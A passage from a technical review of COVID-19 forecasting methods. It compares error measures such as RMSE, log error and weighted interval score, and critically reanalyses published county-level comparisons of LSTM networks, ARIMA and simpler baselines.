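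The percentage doesn't reflect the size of the errors, so a method can score well by winning narrowly in most counties while failing badly in New York. Armstrong and Collopy accept that RMSE is more useful than the scale-free measures for practical decisions. Bracher and colleagues defend giving large places more weight because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting two when four occur, although the percentage error is the same. That argument is good if the forecasts will determine where ventilators go, but weaker if the aim is to find which method forecasts epidemics better in general, because one city's outbreak may determine the result.

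The terms macro and micro do not fully specify how an RMSE is calculated. A researcher could also compute an RMSE for each test day over all counties and then average over days, which gives a different number. Fazeli and colleagues use both terms without giving a formula.

### Population, logarithms and medians

Dividing errors by population allows comparisons between large and small counties, but it can give small counties too much weight. One unexpected death in a county of 2,000 people is an error of 50 per 100,000, the same rate as an error of 1,000 deaths in a county of two million. An unweighted average of these rates mostly reflects chance events in the smallest counties. Weighting the rates by population does not help when the errors are absolute, because it restores the errors in the original counts.

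Another option is to compare logarithms. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) recommends logged or relative measures for weighting places of different sizes more equally. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, worked out what this does to epidemic forecasts. To handle zeros, they added a small number a to both the forecast and the outcome:

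Log error = |log(f + a) − log(y + a)|

They used a = 1. The choice makes little difference when counts are more than five times a, but many county counts are smaller than that.

| Forecast | Outcome | Absolute error | Percentage error | Log error, a = 1 | Log error, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
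| 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.69 | 0.10 |

With a = 1, missing a single death in a county with few deaths adds as much error as missing 200 in a large county. Since thousands of counties had few deaths in spring 2020, a = 10 may be more sensible for daily deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting each place's weight under several values of a. With a = 0.001, the smallest countries in their data received the most weight. Bosse and colleagues removed negative counts before scoring.

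For counts well above zero, the log error is close to a percentage error, but it is the same size whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given factor. It also measures how well a model predicted the growth rate. If daily deaths grow by 8 percent a day (compounded continuously) and the model predicted 5 percent, the log error after ten days is 0.3 in a county of any size. Absolute error, by contrast, is 35 percent larger when a model overestimates the growth rate by three points for ten days than when it underestimates it by the same amount.

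Bosse and colleagues rescored two years of forecasts from seven models for 32 European countries, using both the ordinary and log scales. For a single forecast, the models usually ranked in much the same order on both scales. When scores were averaged over countries and dates, the rankings differed noticeably between the scales, although the combined forecast of all teams stayed first. On the ordinary scale, models were penalized most for predicting a continued rise after a peak. The log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a new wave while numbers were still low, so a county health officer who wants early warning may prefer it.

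Researchers have to take logarithms of the forecasts and counts before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the finished score can reward overconfident forecasts. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Dividing a score by population or past counts keeps it proper, but dividing by the later outcome, as MAPE does, generally does not.

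Medians also limit the influence of a few large counties. The median absolute error over all counties stays the same if New York's error doubles. This measure works well when the places are similar in size. Lynch and Gore used it to compare methods within one geographic level, and used median percentage errors to compare levels. But if more than half of all counties report no deaths in the test window, a forecast of zero everywhere has a median error of zero, and no model can beat it. Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little use for tuning a model, because the median error barely changes when the model improves slightly.

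Averaging the error over only the counties with real outbreaks is often more informative. The researcher should choose these counties by their counts at the forecast origin, for example at least ten deaths by then, because choosing them by deaths in the test window would favour models that always forecast too high.

### Forecasts given as ranges

A point forecast of 12 deaths does not indicate whether 25 would be a surprise. Many teams therefore give ranges, such as an 80 percent interval that should contain the outcome four times out of five. For an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α, the interval score is

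IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

A wide interval has a high score even when it contains the outcome, and a narrow one has a high score when it misses. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the absolute error of the median forecast m:

WIS = [½·|y − m| + (α1/2)·IS1 + … + (αK/2)·ISK] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used 11 intervals, from 10 to 98 percent, but one is enough to show how the score works. Take a median of 12 with an 80 percent interval, so that α = 0.2:

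| 80 percent interval | WIS if 14 die | WIS if 25 die |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 20 | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 to 14 | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| None (point forecast of 12) | 2 | 13 |

A narrow interval scores better than a wide one when the outcome falls inside it and worse when the outcome is far outside it. For a point forecast, the weighted interval score (WIS) equals the absolute error, so both are on the same scale. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used this to compare teams that gave ranges with teams that gave only single numbers.

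WIS depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome of 190 and two forecasts, one of about 60 and the other of about 80. The second has the better WIS because it was closer (88.9 against 105.3 in the *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). The logarithmic score, which instead depends on the probability assigned to the exact outcome, is better for the first forecast because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability.

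Near zero, the weighted interval score (WIS) behaves much like absolute error. Counties with no reported cases or deaths add almost nothing to the average, and large counties dominate it. Bosse and colleagues therefore also calculated the score from log counts, but a prediction interval that includes zero can be extremely wide on that scale. This was one reason the naive model ranked lower on the log scale than on the original scale.

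Adding up the ranges for daily counts does not give the range for their total. If the daily errors are independent and equally variable, the range for a ten-day total is about 3.2 times as wide as the range for one day. If the model predicts a level that is too high or too low, the daily errors tend to fall in the same direction, and the range for the total should be nearer to ten times as wide. A team that wants to be scored on both daily and cumulative counts has to simulate whole ten-day paths and calculate both ranges from them.

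WIS is still widely used. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting and also reports a relative WIS, based on the ratios between every pair of models. When all the models forecast the same counties and dates, the relative WIS is a model's average WIS divided by the baseline's. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) extends WIS with a threshold for how accurate a forecast must be to have practical value.

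Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval, and it should be close to 80 percent for an 80 percent interval. It can be misleading in county data because almost any interval for a county that reports no new cases or deaths includes zero. A model could cover nearly all of these counties but only half of those with outbreaks, and still have overall coverage above 80 percent.

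### Which measures to report together

Studies of countries tend to report several measures. The German and Polish study reported WIS, mean absolute error and coverage. *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (2021) reported the improvement over the naive forecast in mean absolute error, median absolute error and WIS. *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories*, which compared its models with ARIMA on US deaths, reported mean absolute error, mean squared error, coverage and WIS.

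A county study needs more than this because its places differ so much in size. For ten-day forecasts of deaths, a reasonable set is:

- RMSE and mean absolute error on daily counts, with macro and micro averages of the RMSE and the formula for each.
- The absolute error in the ten-day total of new deaths, which is what a hospital ordering supplies needs to know.
- The same figures for a naive forecast that repeats the average daily count of the last week.
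- The log error, with the value of a.
- The percentage of counties in which the network beat ARIMA, with ties counted separately.
- The micro average without the five or ten largest counties.
- WIS and coverage if both models produce ranges, with coverage shown separately for counties that already had outbreaks.

The researcher should name one of these measures as the main one before the test, because with so many, one will often favour the new model by chance. The others help to explain the result. If the network has the lower micro RMSE but ARIMA has the lower error in most counties and on the log scale, the network's advantage comes from a few large outbreaks. If the network has the lower daily RMSE but a larger error in the ten-day total, it probably follows the weekly reporting pattern well but gets the overall level wrong.

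## The UCLA comparison of an LSTM with tuned ARIMA, table by table

Fazeli and colleagues compared DWLSTM, their pooled network, with two ARIMA models, the fixed ARIMA(1,2,0) and ARIMA*, whose order they chose with ADF tests and AIC. They made the comparison on counts from 1 March to 5 May 2020, using k-fold validation, and again in July 2020.

### The early results

These are the macro-average RMSEs for the early data with a 10-day window:

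| Counts scored | DWLSTM | ARIMA* | DWLSTM's error relative to ARIMA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths | 15.62 | 91.06 | 83% lower |
| Daily cases | 70.44 | 184.27 | 62% lower |
| Daily deaths, after training on normalised cumulative deaths | 14.68 | 18.34 | 20% lower |
| Daily deaths, without New York State's counties | 5.35 | 5.07 | 6% higher |

The first row appears to show a very large lead, but the two rows of death results at the bottom, from the same weeks, show a modest lead and a near tie.

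### What the change of target did

Training on cumulative deaths narrowed the gap between the two methods' errors by 95 percent. ARIMA*'s error fell by 80 percent, while DWLSTM's fell only slightly, from 15.62 to 14.68.

A well-tuned ARIMA model should not behave like this. Lowering d by one turns a good model of the totals into an equally good model of the daily counts, so a search over models of the daily counts could have found the second model.

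Normalising the totals probably doesn't explain the improvement either. Dividing a county's series by a constant shrinks ARIMA's forecasts by the same factor, and converting them back to deaths reverses the change. Normalisation could still help if the software had trouble fitting large numbers, or if the method was not a simple division.

Too much differencing may be a cause. In the earlier worked example, fitting the same order to daily counts instead of totals raised the ten-day forecast from 186 deaths to 416. But Fazeli and colleagues do not give the orders they selected, so this remains a guess.

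Outliers could have done similar damage. In the European case counts that Kufel studied, a single outlier could produce an explosive forecast. In *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model*, Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2020) describe a related problem with their own epidemic model, which tended to overfit when they chose its settings separately for places with few infections. Most counties had few infections, so the researchers gave each county its state's settings instead.

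A few very large forecast errors can greatly inflate an average. Suppose a study scores 150 counties, and ARIMA has an RMSE of 18 in 140 of them but diverges in the other ten, with an RMSE of about 1,100 in each. The macro average would be about 91, while the median over counties would still be 18. A plot of the ten worst forecasts would make the fault obvious.

A fairer comparison uses each method's better result, 14.68 for DWLSTM and 18.34 for ARIMA*. The 20 percent difference is still useful if it is real, but it is much smaller than 83 percent. DWLSTM's lead on daily cases may also be overstated, because whatever went wrong with ARIMA* on daily deaths could have affected daily cases too.

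### Leaving out New York

By 28 April 2020, New York State had recorded 17,638 deaths and 295,106 cases, according to the COVID Tracking Project's *Published data* (2020). That was roughly three in ten of the country's total for each. DWLSTM's lead over ARIMA* depended on this one state. Without its 62 counties, ARIMA* had a slightly lower error, 5.07 against DWLSTM's 5.35. The difference is too small to count as a win for ARIMA*, since training the same network from different random weights can easily change its error by more than 6 percent.

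The network may really have forecast New York better. Its loss function gives extra weight to periods with large counts, and its mobility data showed the lockdown weeks before deaths began to fall. An ARIMA model uses only past deaths, so it cannot forecast a change in trend until the counts begin to show it.

Leakage from the validation could produce the same result. Fazeli and colleagues do not say whether their folds consisted of dates or counties. Leakage through either kind of fold would help the network most in New York, which had several counties with similar curves and the largest rise and fall in the data.

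New York City's probable deaths may also have worsened ARIMA's forecasts. If the death series recorded all 3,778 on 14 April, an ARIMA(1,2,0) model of the totals with φ1 = −0.5 and a forecast origin on that day would eventually forecast about 2,500 extra deaths a day. A pooled network trained on many counties might react less strongly to the jump because it had learned typical growth, but a forecaster could get most of that advantage by removing the jump by hand.

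Fazeli and colleagues warn that the lower errors without New York do not necessarily mean better forecasts, because both models then tended to underestimate rising counts. Predicting a surge is more useful to a hospital than a slightly lower average error, so the warning matters to anyone considering dropping a difficult state from the training data.

The paper's explanation is that too few steep rises remained in the data after New York was excluded. This works for the network but not for an ARIMA model fitted separately to each county. Such a model of Cook County, Illinois, uses no data from New York, so its forecasts are the same whether or not New York is in the data set. If ARIMA* underestimated rises elsewhere, it must have done so before the exclusion too. A likely reason is that the forecasts of many ARIMA models level off while deaths are still accelerating.

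### Forecasting zero everywhere

A forecast of zero deaths in every county needs no data or fitting, and for a long time it was right in most counties. Desmet and Wacziarg found that 72 percent of US counties had no COVID-19 deaths by 8 April 2020, and half had five or fewer cases.

The error of this forecast is simply the reported count, so its RMSE can be estimated from published totals. Assume that the study scored all 3,143 counties, that the country had about 2,000 deaths a day, roughly the level of late April, and that no daily count was negative. For a county with D deaths in ten days, the RMSE of the zero forecast is lowest if the deaths fall evenly over the days and highest if they all fall on one day:

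D/10 ≤ RMSE ≤ D/√10

Adding up the counties gives 20,000 deaths in ten days. The macro average is therefore between 20,000/(10 × 3,143) = 0.64 and 20,000/(√10 × 3,143) = 2.0.

DWLSTM's error on daily deaths was 15.62, nearly eight times the upper figure. The result does not depend much on the choice of ten days in late April. If the test days ran from 1 March to 5 May, with about 70,000 deaths, the zero forecast would score at most 2.7. Without New York State, and assuming 1,550 deaths a day in the other states, the zero forecast would score between 0.5 and 1.6, while DWLSTM and ARIMA* both scored above 5.

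Read literally, the table implies that a forecast of zero deaths in every county would have beaten every model in it. But that reading is questionable, because an average RMSE of 15.62 across 3,143 counties would mean that the county errors add up to about 49,000 deaths a day, and those of ARIMA* on daily deaths would add up to 286,000.

The New York exclusion points the same way. Removing 62 counties out of 3,143 could only lower the average of ARIMA* from 18.34 to 5.07 if the errors in those 62 averaged 678 deaths a day each. New York's highest daily count for the whole state was 998, according to *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*. (Using 91.06 as the starting point would make the implied errors larger still.)

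Fazeli and colleagues probably averaged something else, and they do not say which counties they scored. They may have computed an RMSE over all counties for each day and then averaged over days. That method gives large counties much more weight and makes the zero forecast score worse.

New York City's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Daily Data Summary* (2020) reported 9,562 confirmed deaths as of 20 April. Ten days later the city had confirmed about 13,000, an average increase of 344 a day. The table below uses that daily figure for the city. The low end of each range is based on no deaths elsewhere, and the high end on 1,650 a day elsewhere, with no other county above 100.

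| How the RMSE is averaged | Zero forecast, daily deaths |
|---|---|
| Mean of the county RMSEs | 0.6–2.0 |
| RMSE over counties for each day, New York City as one unit | 6–10 |
| RMSE over counties for each day, five boroughs with equal counts | 3–8 |

The first row uses the earlier bounds instead of the city's count. Even in the second row, the zero forecast scores better than DWLSTM's 15.62. The limit of 100 deaths a day is an assumption, but raising it to 311, the highest daily count for all of New Jersey, only brings the figure to 14. During the city's worst week, when it averaged 566 deaths a day according to *COVID-19 Outbreak*, the range in the second row would be 10 to 12.

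Another possibility is that Fazeli and colleagues scored only counties with substantial outbreaks, which would be reasonable. *Estimating and explaining the spread of COVID-19 at the county level*, for example, analysed counties separately only if they had at least 100 deaths by 23 May 2020. The zero forecast does much worse when the average includes fewer counties without deaths. If all 2,000 daily deaths occurred in N counties, the zero forecast's macro average would be between 2,000/N and 6,325/N.

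The zero forecast's error would then equal DWLSTM's 15.62 at somewhere between 128 and 405 counties. Large counties report deaths on most days, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end. ARIMA*, with an error of 91.06, would beat the zero forecast only on a set of fewer than 69 counties, and the limit could be lower. The network could therefore beat the zero forecast on a set of 100 hard-hit counties but do worse than it on the full list.

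The same calculation for cases is more favourable to the network under one of the definitions. With 29,000 new cases a day nationally, the zero forecast's macro average over all counties would be between 9 and 29, well below DWLSTM's 70.44. But if the RMSE is computed over counties for each day, New York City alone would bring the zero forecast's error to 92 in the week of 29 March, when the city averaged 5,132 cases a day. DWLSTM would beat that, but ARIMA*, at 184.27, might not.

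These estimates are not enough to determine how well DWLSTM forecast, but they show that the published errors cannot be interpreted without the list of counties and the formula. A row for the zero forecast, computed on the same counties and days, would have shown directly how well DWLSTM did.

### The July test

In July 2020, the macro RMSE for deaths was 4.43 for DWLSTM, 29.98 for ARIMA* and 57.19 for ARIMA(1,2,0), the borrowed order. ARIMA*'s error was about seven times DWLSTM's and ARIMA(1,2,0)'s was about 13 times, so comparing the network only with the borrowed order would have made its advantage look larger.

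On the July data, the error of ARIMA* was still nearly seven times DWLSTM's, a slightly wider ratio than in the early test on daily deaths. By July, hard-hit counties had three or four months of counts, enough to estimate one or two coefficients reasonably well, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason for ARIMA's poor results. A systematic problem, such as an unsuitable value of d or a few explosive forecasts, would fit both tests better. Repeating the switch to cumulative deaths on the July data would be a simple way to check.

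DWLSTM's error fell from 15.62 in the early test to 4.43 in July, but this is weak evidence that more data improved the network. The error of ARIMA* fell by 67 percent over the same interval, nearly as much as the network's 72 percent. Fewer people were dying each day in July, and New York's outbreak had subsided, which left less room for large errors.

The zero forecast would also have had a lower error in July. If the country had 1,000 deaths a day, the zero forecast's macro average over all counties would be at most 1.8, even if the test covered the entire month. Again, 4.43 is either worse than forecasting no deaths or an average over a smaller set of counties.

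### The state-level table

Fazeli and colleagues also compared DWLSTM's state forecasts with those of seven other models, most of them versions of the SEIR model. The seven models' errors appear to come from Srivastava and colleagues, because five of the figures are identical to theirs.

| Model | Counts used for scoring | Daily RMSE in Srivastava and colleagues | In Fazeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
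| UCLA SuEIR | The New York Times | 22.97 | 22.97 |
| Youyang Gu | Johns Hopkins | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| Covid19Sim | Johns Hopkins | 27.82 | 27.82 |
| Columbia | USAFacts | 32.36 | 32.36 |
| CovidActNow | The New York Times | 33.08 | 27.78 |
| Iowa State | The New York Times | 35.41 | 26.67 |
| Johns Hopkins | USAFacts | 48.97 | 48.97 |

Iowa State's figure in the last column is the same as Youyang Gu's, which suggests a copying error. Both discrepancies make the other models look better than they were, so neither favors DWLSTM.

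The different test periods are a bigger problem. Srivastava and colleagues used forecasts the teams released each week between 10 May and 28 June 2020. For each release, they computed every state's RMSE over the next 14 days and averaged it over the states. Fazeli and colleagues tested DWLSTM on other dates, with counts from another source. Srivastava and colleagues caution that a higher RMSE in one week than in another doesn't necessarily mean a worse forecast, because errors tend to rise with the number of deaths. A comparison across periods can therefore favour the model tested when there were fewer deaths.

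The seven models were not all scored on the same counts. Srivastava and colleagues scored each model against the source its team had used, and in a few states the sources differed by more than 150 deaths. To compare all the models directly, they used the 31 states where the three sources agreed. Their own model's error was between 22 and 24 on the full data sets and 48.74 on the 31 states. UCLA SuEIR's error was slightly higher than their model's on the newspaper's counts but slightly lower, at 48.13, on the 31 states. The choice of states can double an error and swap the top two models, so the state-level table cannot show how DWLSTM ranks among the seven.

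The seven teams had also published their forecasts before the outcomes were known. A researcher who tests a model afterwards can adjust its design, inputs and loss function until the results look good, even without meaning to.

### Which part of the network helped

Even if the network's 20 percent lead on early deaths is real, the LSTM may have little to do with it, because the network also had extra inputs, pooling and a weighted loss that ARIMA* lacked. Fazeli and colleagues did not isolate the LSTM's contribution with an ablation study, which removes one component at a time and measures how much the error rises.

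Four additional runs would go a long way:

| Additional run | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression on counts, fitted to all counties together | Separate ARIMA models | Pooling |
| The same regression with mobility, census and hospital data | The regression on counts alone | Extra inputs |
| DWLSTM with its LSTM replaced by an ordinary layer that reads the whole input window at once | DWLSTM | Recurrence |
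| DWLSTM trained on unweighted squared error | DWLSTM | The weighted loss |

All four runs need the same counties, test days and forecast origins. The third run matters most for the claim that a recurrent network forecasts better than ARIMA, because with an input window of a week or two, an ordinary layer might do just as well as a recurrent one.

The tables do support DWLSTM in one respect. Its error on daily deaths was nearly the same whether it trained on daily or cumulative counts, while the error of ARIMA* changed fivefold. A forecaster modeling three thousand counties with no time to inspect each fit has good reason to prefer a method less sensitive to such choices.

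DWLSTM also needs only a short stretch of past counts, which Fazeli and colleagues see as an advantage where records are unreliable. ARIMA(1,2,0) without a constant likewise needs only the last three values to forecast once its coefficient, φ1, has been estimated. Older errors in the counts affect its forecasts only through that estimate.

A researcher could test directly which model depends less on a clean history by adding artificial faults to the data. They could move a week of a county's deaths onto a single day, two weeks before the forecast origin, leave the test counts unchanged, then refit both models and measure how far their forecasts shift. Repeating this with the fault two days before the origin would be a harder test for both, because the network's short input window would then contain the faulty count too.

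## Other comparisons made on data from the first months

Lynch and Gore used even shorter series than Fazeli and colleagues and compared ARIMA with simpler methods instead of a network. They forecast cumulative cases for Virginia's counties, its 35 health districts and the whole state, using counts from 7 March to 22 April 2020. Besides the naive forecast and ARIMA, they tried a moving average, an autoregressive model, ARMA (ARIMA without differencing), Holt-Winters exponential smoothing (which gives recent days more weight) and a growth-rate method. They made over 216,000 forecasts of one, three or seven days, each using either the last one, three or seven days of data or all the data since the first case.

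In the counties, ARIMA's median error was always higher than ARMA's, which was always higher than the moving average's. Lynch and Gore conclude that forecasters should not use ARIMA or ARMA on a few weeks of early data in places like Virginia.

The test can't support a claim that strong, because it used a fixed ARIMA(1,1,1) for every county. Differencing three days of totals leaves only two numbers to estimate φ, θ and the error variance. Even by the end of the period, counties had an average of only 26 days of data (3,464 observations in 133 counties). The software may have added to the problem, because R's standard ARIMA function leaves out the constant when a series is differenced. With d = 1, the forecast total therefore levels off and forecast new cases fade to zero.

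*Application of one-, three-, and seven-day forecasts during early onset* (Lynch and Gore, 2021), a companion paper on the data, describes runs of 18 ARIMA orders, with p and q from 1 to 3 and d of 1 or 2. The main study reports only ARIMA(1,1,1). Every order in the set has at least one autoregressive and one moving-average term, so the set excludes ARIMA(1,2,0) and other simple models that suit short series. A fairer test would choose the order using forecasts made in March and score it in April.

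ARIMA did better on the state total. With seven days of data and a seven-day forecast, it had the lowest median error, 312 cases, but the difference from the other methods was not significant.

### A moving average that beat the naive forecast

The lowest median error in the counties was 0.67 cases, for a next-day forecast from a three-day moving average. The naive next-day forecast had the same error. Lynch and Gore report that the moving-average forecast was significantly better than 39 of the 59 other combinations of method, look-back and horizon, but 40 of those 59 were forecasts of three or seven days, which are harder.

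The longer forecasts are more puzzling. The table gives the median errors in cases per county.

| Forecast length | Naive | Moving average, last 3 days | Moving average, all earlier days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 3 days | 1.30 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 7 days | 2.43 | 1.69 | 1.73 |

(Each score is the median error over all the days in the forecast, so the seven-day figure mostly reflects the fourth day.)

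An ordinary moving average of a county's cumulative totals should not be able to forecast more accurately than the naive forecast, which repeats the latest total. Unless the county revises its total downward, the average of past totals can't exceed the latest one, and future totals can't fall below it, so the naive forecast is always at least as close. For example, if the totals are 10, 12 and 14 and the next is 16, the average of the last three is 12, which is off by 4, while the naive forecast of 14 is off by 2.

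The last column is even harder to explain, because an average over the whole epidemic should be far below the current total. Yet for the state, this version had a median error of 33 cases over three days. The best method using a single day of data, which was not the naive forecast, had an error of 318.

Lynch and Gore call the method MA(1), but the ARIMA model of that name would not explain the result either, because it forecasts the mean of the series from the second forecast day on.

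The software may explain this. They built the moving average with R's "forecast" package and the other ARIMA-type models with a different one. According to R Documentation's *Moving-average smoothing*, the package's moving-average function averages the days on both sides of each date. When a series rises by the same amount each day, the average of yesterday, today and tomorrow equals today's value. If the series given to this function included the forecast days, the "forecasts" were calculated using the values they were supposed to predict.

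There may also be a more innocent explanation. The package's general forecasting function fits an exponential-smoothing model, which can include a trend, to any plain series it receives. If Lynch and Gore smoothed only past data and passed the smoothed series to that function, their moving average was really a trend forecast, which could fairly beat a flat one. Anyone can check this in their public code, *Short-range Early Phase COVID-19 Forecasting R-Project and Data* (2020). Under either explanation, the result is poor evidence for their conclusion that the totals had a stationary mean and did not need differencing.

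The growth-rate method uses information from other counties. It draws many growth rates between the county's latest rate and the state's and averages the resulting forecasts, so the result falls about halfway between the two. Among methods that used only one day of data, it had the lowest median error for health districts and for the state at every horizon. The naive forecast was best for single counties, but none of the differences at that level were significant.

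### The Berkeley forecasts of county deaths

Altieri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, forecast cumulative deaths with a published method that combines two predictors. They did not test ARIMA or a neural network, but their forecasts are a useful standard for both because they are simple, cover counties across the country and were in use at the time.

One is the straight line through a county's last four totals. If the new deaths on the last three days were n1, n2 and n3, the least-squares slope is

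slope = 0.3·n1 + 0.4·n2 + 0.3·n3

so the forecast is close to repeating the average daily count of the last three days.

The other is an exponential predictor with the same coefficients for every county. In its basic form, with D(t) for the total on day t, it is

D(t+1) = exp[β0 + β1·log(D(t) + 1)]

Altieri and colleagues fitted the predictor to all days after each county's third death, so that data from counties hit early could inform forecasts for those hit later. The version in their final method adds the logarithms of the county's cases and of its neighbours' total cases and deaths. For a seven-day forecast, these added inputs are seven days old, so they are known for every day of the forecast. The predictor is recursive and resembles the pooled autoregressive baseline that a network should have to beat.

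The two forecasts are averaged with weights that depend on recent accuracy in that county:

weight ∝ exp{−0.5·[s(t) + 0.5·s(t−1) + 0.25·s(t−2) + … ]}

Here s(i) is the absolute difference between the square roots of the forecast and actual totals on day i, for forecasts made three days ahead. The sum covers seven days, and the latest day counts for about half of it.

If s has been 1 every day for one predictor and 3 for the other, the first gets 88 percent of the weight. In a county with 400 deaths, s is 1 when the forecast is 361 or 441. In a county with four deaths, even a forecast of seven gives an s of only 0.65, so the weights stay fairly even in counties with few deaths, where there is little evidence about which predictor is better.

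The next table gives the errors from 22 March to 20 June 2020. For each day, Altieri and colleagues averaged the percentage errors over counties with at least ten deaths. The last column gives the 90th percentile of those daily averages, and the other figures are medians.

| Predictor | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days, worst tenth of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, separate for each county | 39.6% | 226% | above 301% |
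| Exponential, shared | 28.7% | 62.5% | above 55% |
| Shared, with demographics and health data | 62.3% | 552% | above 117% |
| Shared, with cases and neighbouring counties | 18.5% | 31.2% | above 52% |
| Linear, separate for each county | 18.6% | 33.2% | above 56% |
| Combination of the last two | 15.1% | 26.5% | above 42% |

The linear predictor did about as well as the best shared predictor, although it used only four numbers from each county. Combining the two lowered the seven-day error by 19 percent compared with the linear predictor alone. A network that halves the error of a poorly fitted ARIMA model may still be less accurate than either predictor.

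Pooling data across counties improved the exponential model, and adding data on recent cases and neighbouring counties improved it further. But adding population density, hospital beds, age, smoking and disease rates more than doubled the seven-day error. Altieri and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by feeding forecasts back into the model. Mobility data did not improve their best predictors either. A network might still benefit from such inputs because it can combine them in other ways, but these results make it risky to assume that many inputs give it an advantage.

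The combination did not always beat the linear predictor. Measured in deaths instead of percentages, its median three-day error was 5.98 per county, compared with 5.93 for the linear predictor. At 14 days its median error was lower, but on the worst tenth of days its average error exceeded 82 deaths, compared with 57 for the linear predictor. The shared exponential predictor overshot badly on some dates, and the combination's weights adjusted too late.

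These errors are probably a little too low, because Altieri and colleagues chose the number of days in each fit, the weighting formula and the pair of predictors partly by their results over the same months. After they corrected a mistake in their scoring code, the median seven-day error in deaths was 29 percent higher than first reported, and the five-day error was 16 percent higher.

Their method for prediction intervals would work equally well with ARIMA or a network. It takes the largest relative error from the last five forecasts at the same horizon and applies it in both directions. If the forecast is 200 deaths and the largest recent error was 15 percent, the interval runs from 170 to 230. If the lower end is below the latest total, it is raised to that total. If the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six errors, it will be the largest one time in six, so coverage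 should be about 83 percent.

In counties with at least ten deaths, the seven-day and 14-day intervals each contained the outcome 88 percent of the time on average. But the 14-day intervals were very wide. In the typical county, their average width was slightly more than the death total, compared with just under half the total for the seven-day intervals.

### ARIMA on groups of similar counties

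Pooling counties is another way to deal with sparse counts. Lucic, Ghazzai and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating County-Level Socioeconomic Data for COVID-19 Forecasting in the United States*, sorted the counties into nine clusters by demographics and economic output, then modelled new cases and deaths per 100,000 people in each cluster. Their data run to late October 2020, well past the first wave, but they trained each model on only 56 days, the same length of history as a county had before the last ten-day test window in the spring.

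They used a seasonal ARIMA model with a weekly term, and for deaths they added the cases from 14 days earlier. The baseline was a seasonal random walk, which takes the count from the same day last week and adds the latest week-on-week change:

forecast for tomorrow = y(t−6) + [y(t) − y(t−7)]

If 30 people died on this weekday last week, 25 died the next day, and 36 died today, the forecast for tomorrow is 31 (36 + 25 − 30). This is a better naive forecast than repeating the latest count when reporting follows a weekly cycle, but it includes the noise from three days of data.

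The researchers moved the training window forward two weeks at a time and scored the first seven days of each forecast. ARIMA had the lower mean absolute error in seven of the nine clusters, for both cases and deaths. The table shows the case results for five clusters.

| Cluster | Population | ARIMA | Seasonal random walk | ARIMA's error relative to random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-majority counties | 79.4 million | 1.18 | 1.16 | 2% higher |
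| Major metropolitan areas | 81.9 million | 1.99 | 2.37 | 16% lower |
| Latino-majority counties | 20.9 million | 3.50 | 4.80 | 27% lower |
| Hawaii | 1.2 million | 1.55 | 2.44 | 37% lower |
| Native American-majority counties | 0.8 million | 6.37 | 9.66 | 34% lower |

ARIMA gained most in the two smallest clusters, where counts are noisiest and estimating how much of a change will last helps most. Among the five clusters with more than 30 million people, the two methods' errors were within 6 percent of each other in all but the metropolitan cluster. ARIMA's seven wins out of nine are not decisive, because it would win at least seven about 9 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good and the clusters independent.

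Lucic and colleagues also show why a close fit to past data is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. In the large White-majority cluster, ARIMA's error on the training data was 15 percent lower than the random walk's, but its forecasts were slightly worse than the random walk's.

The study reports 16 forecasts, which would need at least 273 days of data, but late March to late October is only about 210 days. The series probably began in January. If so, some of the training windows contained almost no cases, which would explain why several of the lowest errors are zero or close to it.

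The summed cluster forecasts predicted national cases with 3 percent less error than a single national ARIMA model. For deaths the error was 68 percent lower, but that comparison covers a single week. The researchers also applied the cluster models to individual counties to map risk for the winter, but they did not score those forecasts, so the study supports ARIMA only for groups of counties. It did not test a neural network, though Lucic and colleagues suggest LSTMs as a next step.

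### Early county networks and their baselines

Few of the early county networks faced a tuned ARIMA model as DWLSTM did. CLEIR-Net's only baseline was a forecast of no new cases.

COVINet first appeared in May 2020. It passes 14 days of a county's cumulative counts through an LSTM and a GRU in parallel, joins their outputs to fixed county features and forecasts the total seven days later. The first version had average relative errors of about 1 percent for cases in the ten worst-hit counties, and 1 to 3 percent for deaths, at horizons of up to a week. Relative errors on cumulative totals can be small even when a forecast is poor. If a county's total is growing by 0.5 percent a day, a forecast of no new cases is only 3.4 percent too low on the seventh day.

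In *COVINet*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a later version of the network on data to 26 January 2021, added its county forecasts up to states and compared them with those of ten models from the Forecast Hub. None of the ten is labelled ARIMA. The closest to a simple time-series rule is the Hub's baseline, which carries the latest weekly count forward. The table gives the seven-day errors for COVINet, the two competitors with the lowest absolute error and the baseline.

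| Model | Mean absolute error, top 10 states | Mean absolute error, all states | Mean relative error, all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVINet | 159.0 | 49.5 | 1.07% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 163.1 | 58.0 | 0.79% |
| CDC ensemble | 167.9 | 58.1 | 0.77% |
| Hub baseline | 186.2 | 71.6 | 1.00% |

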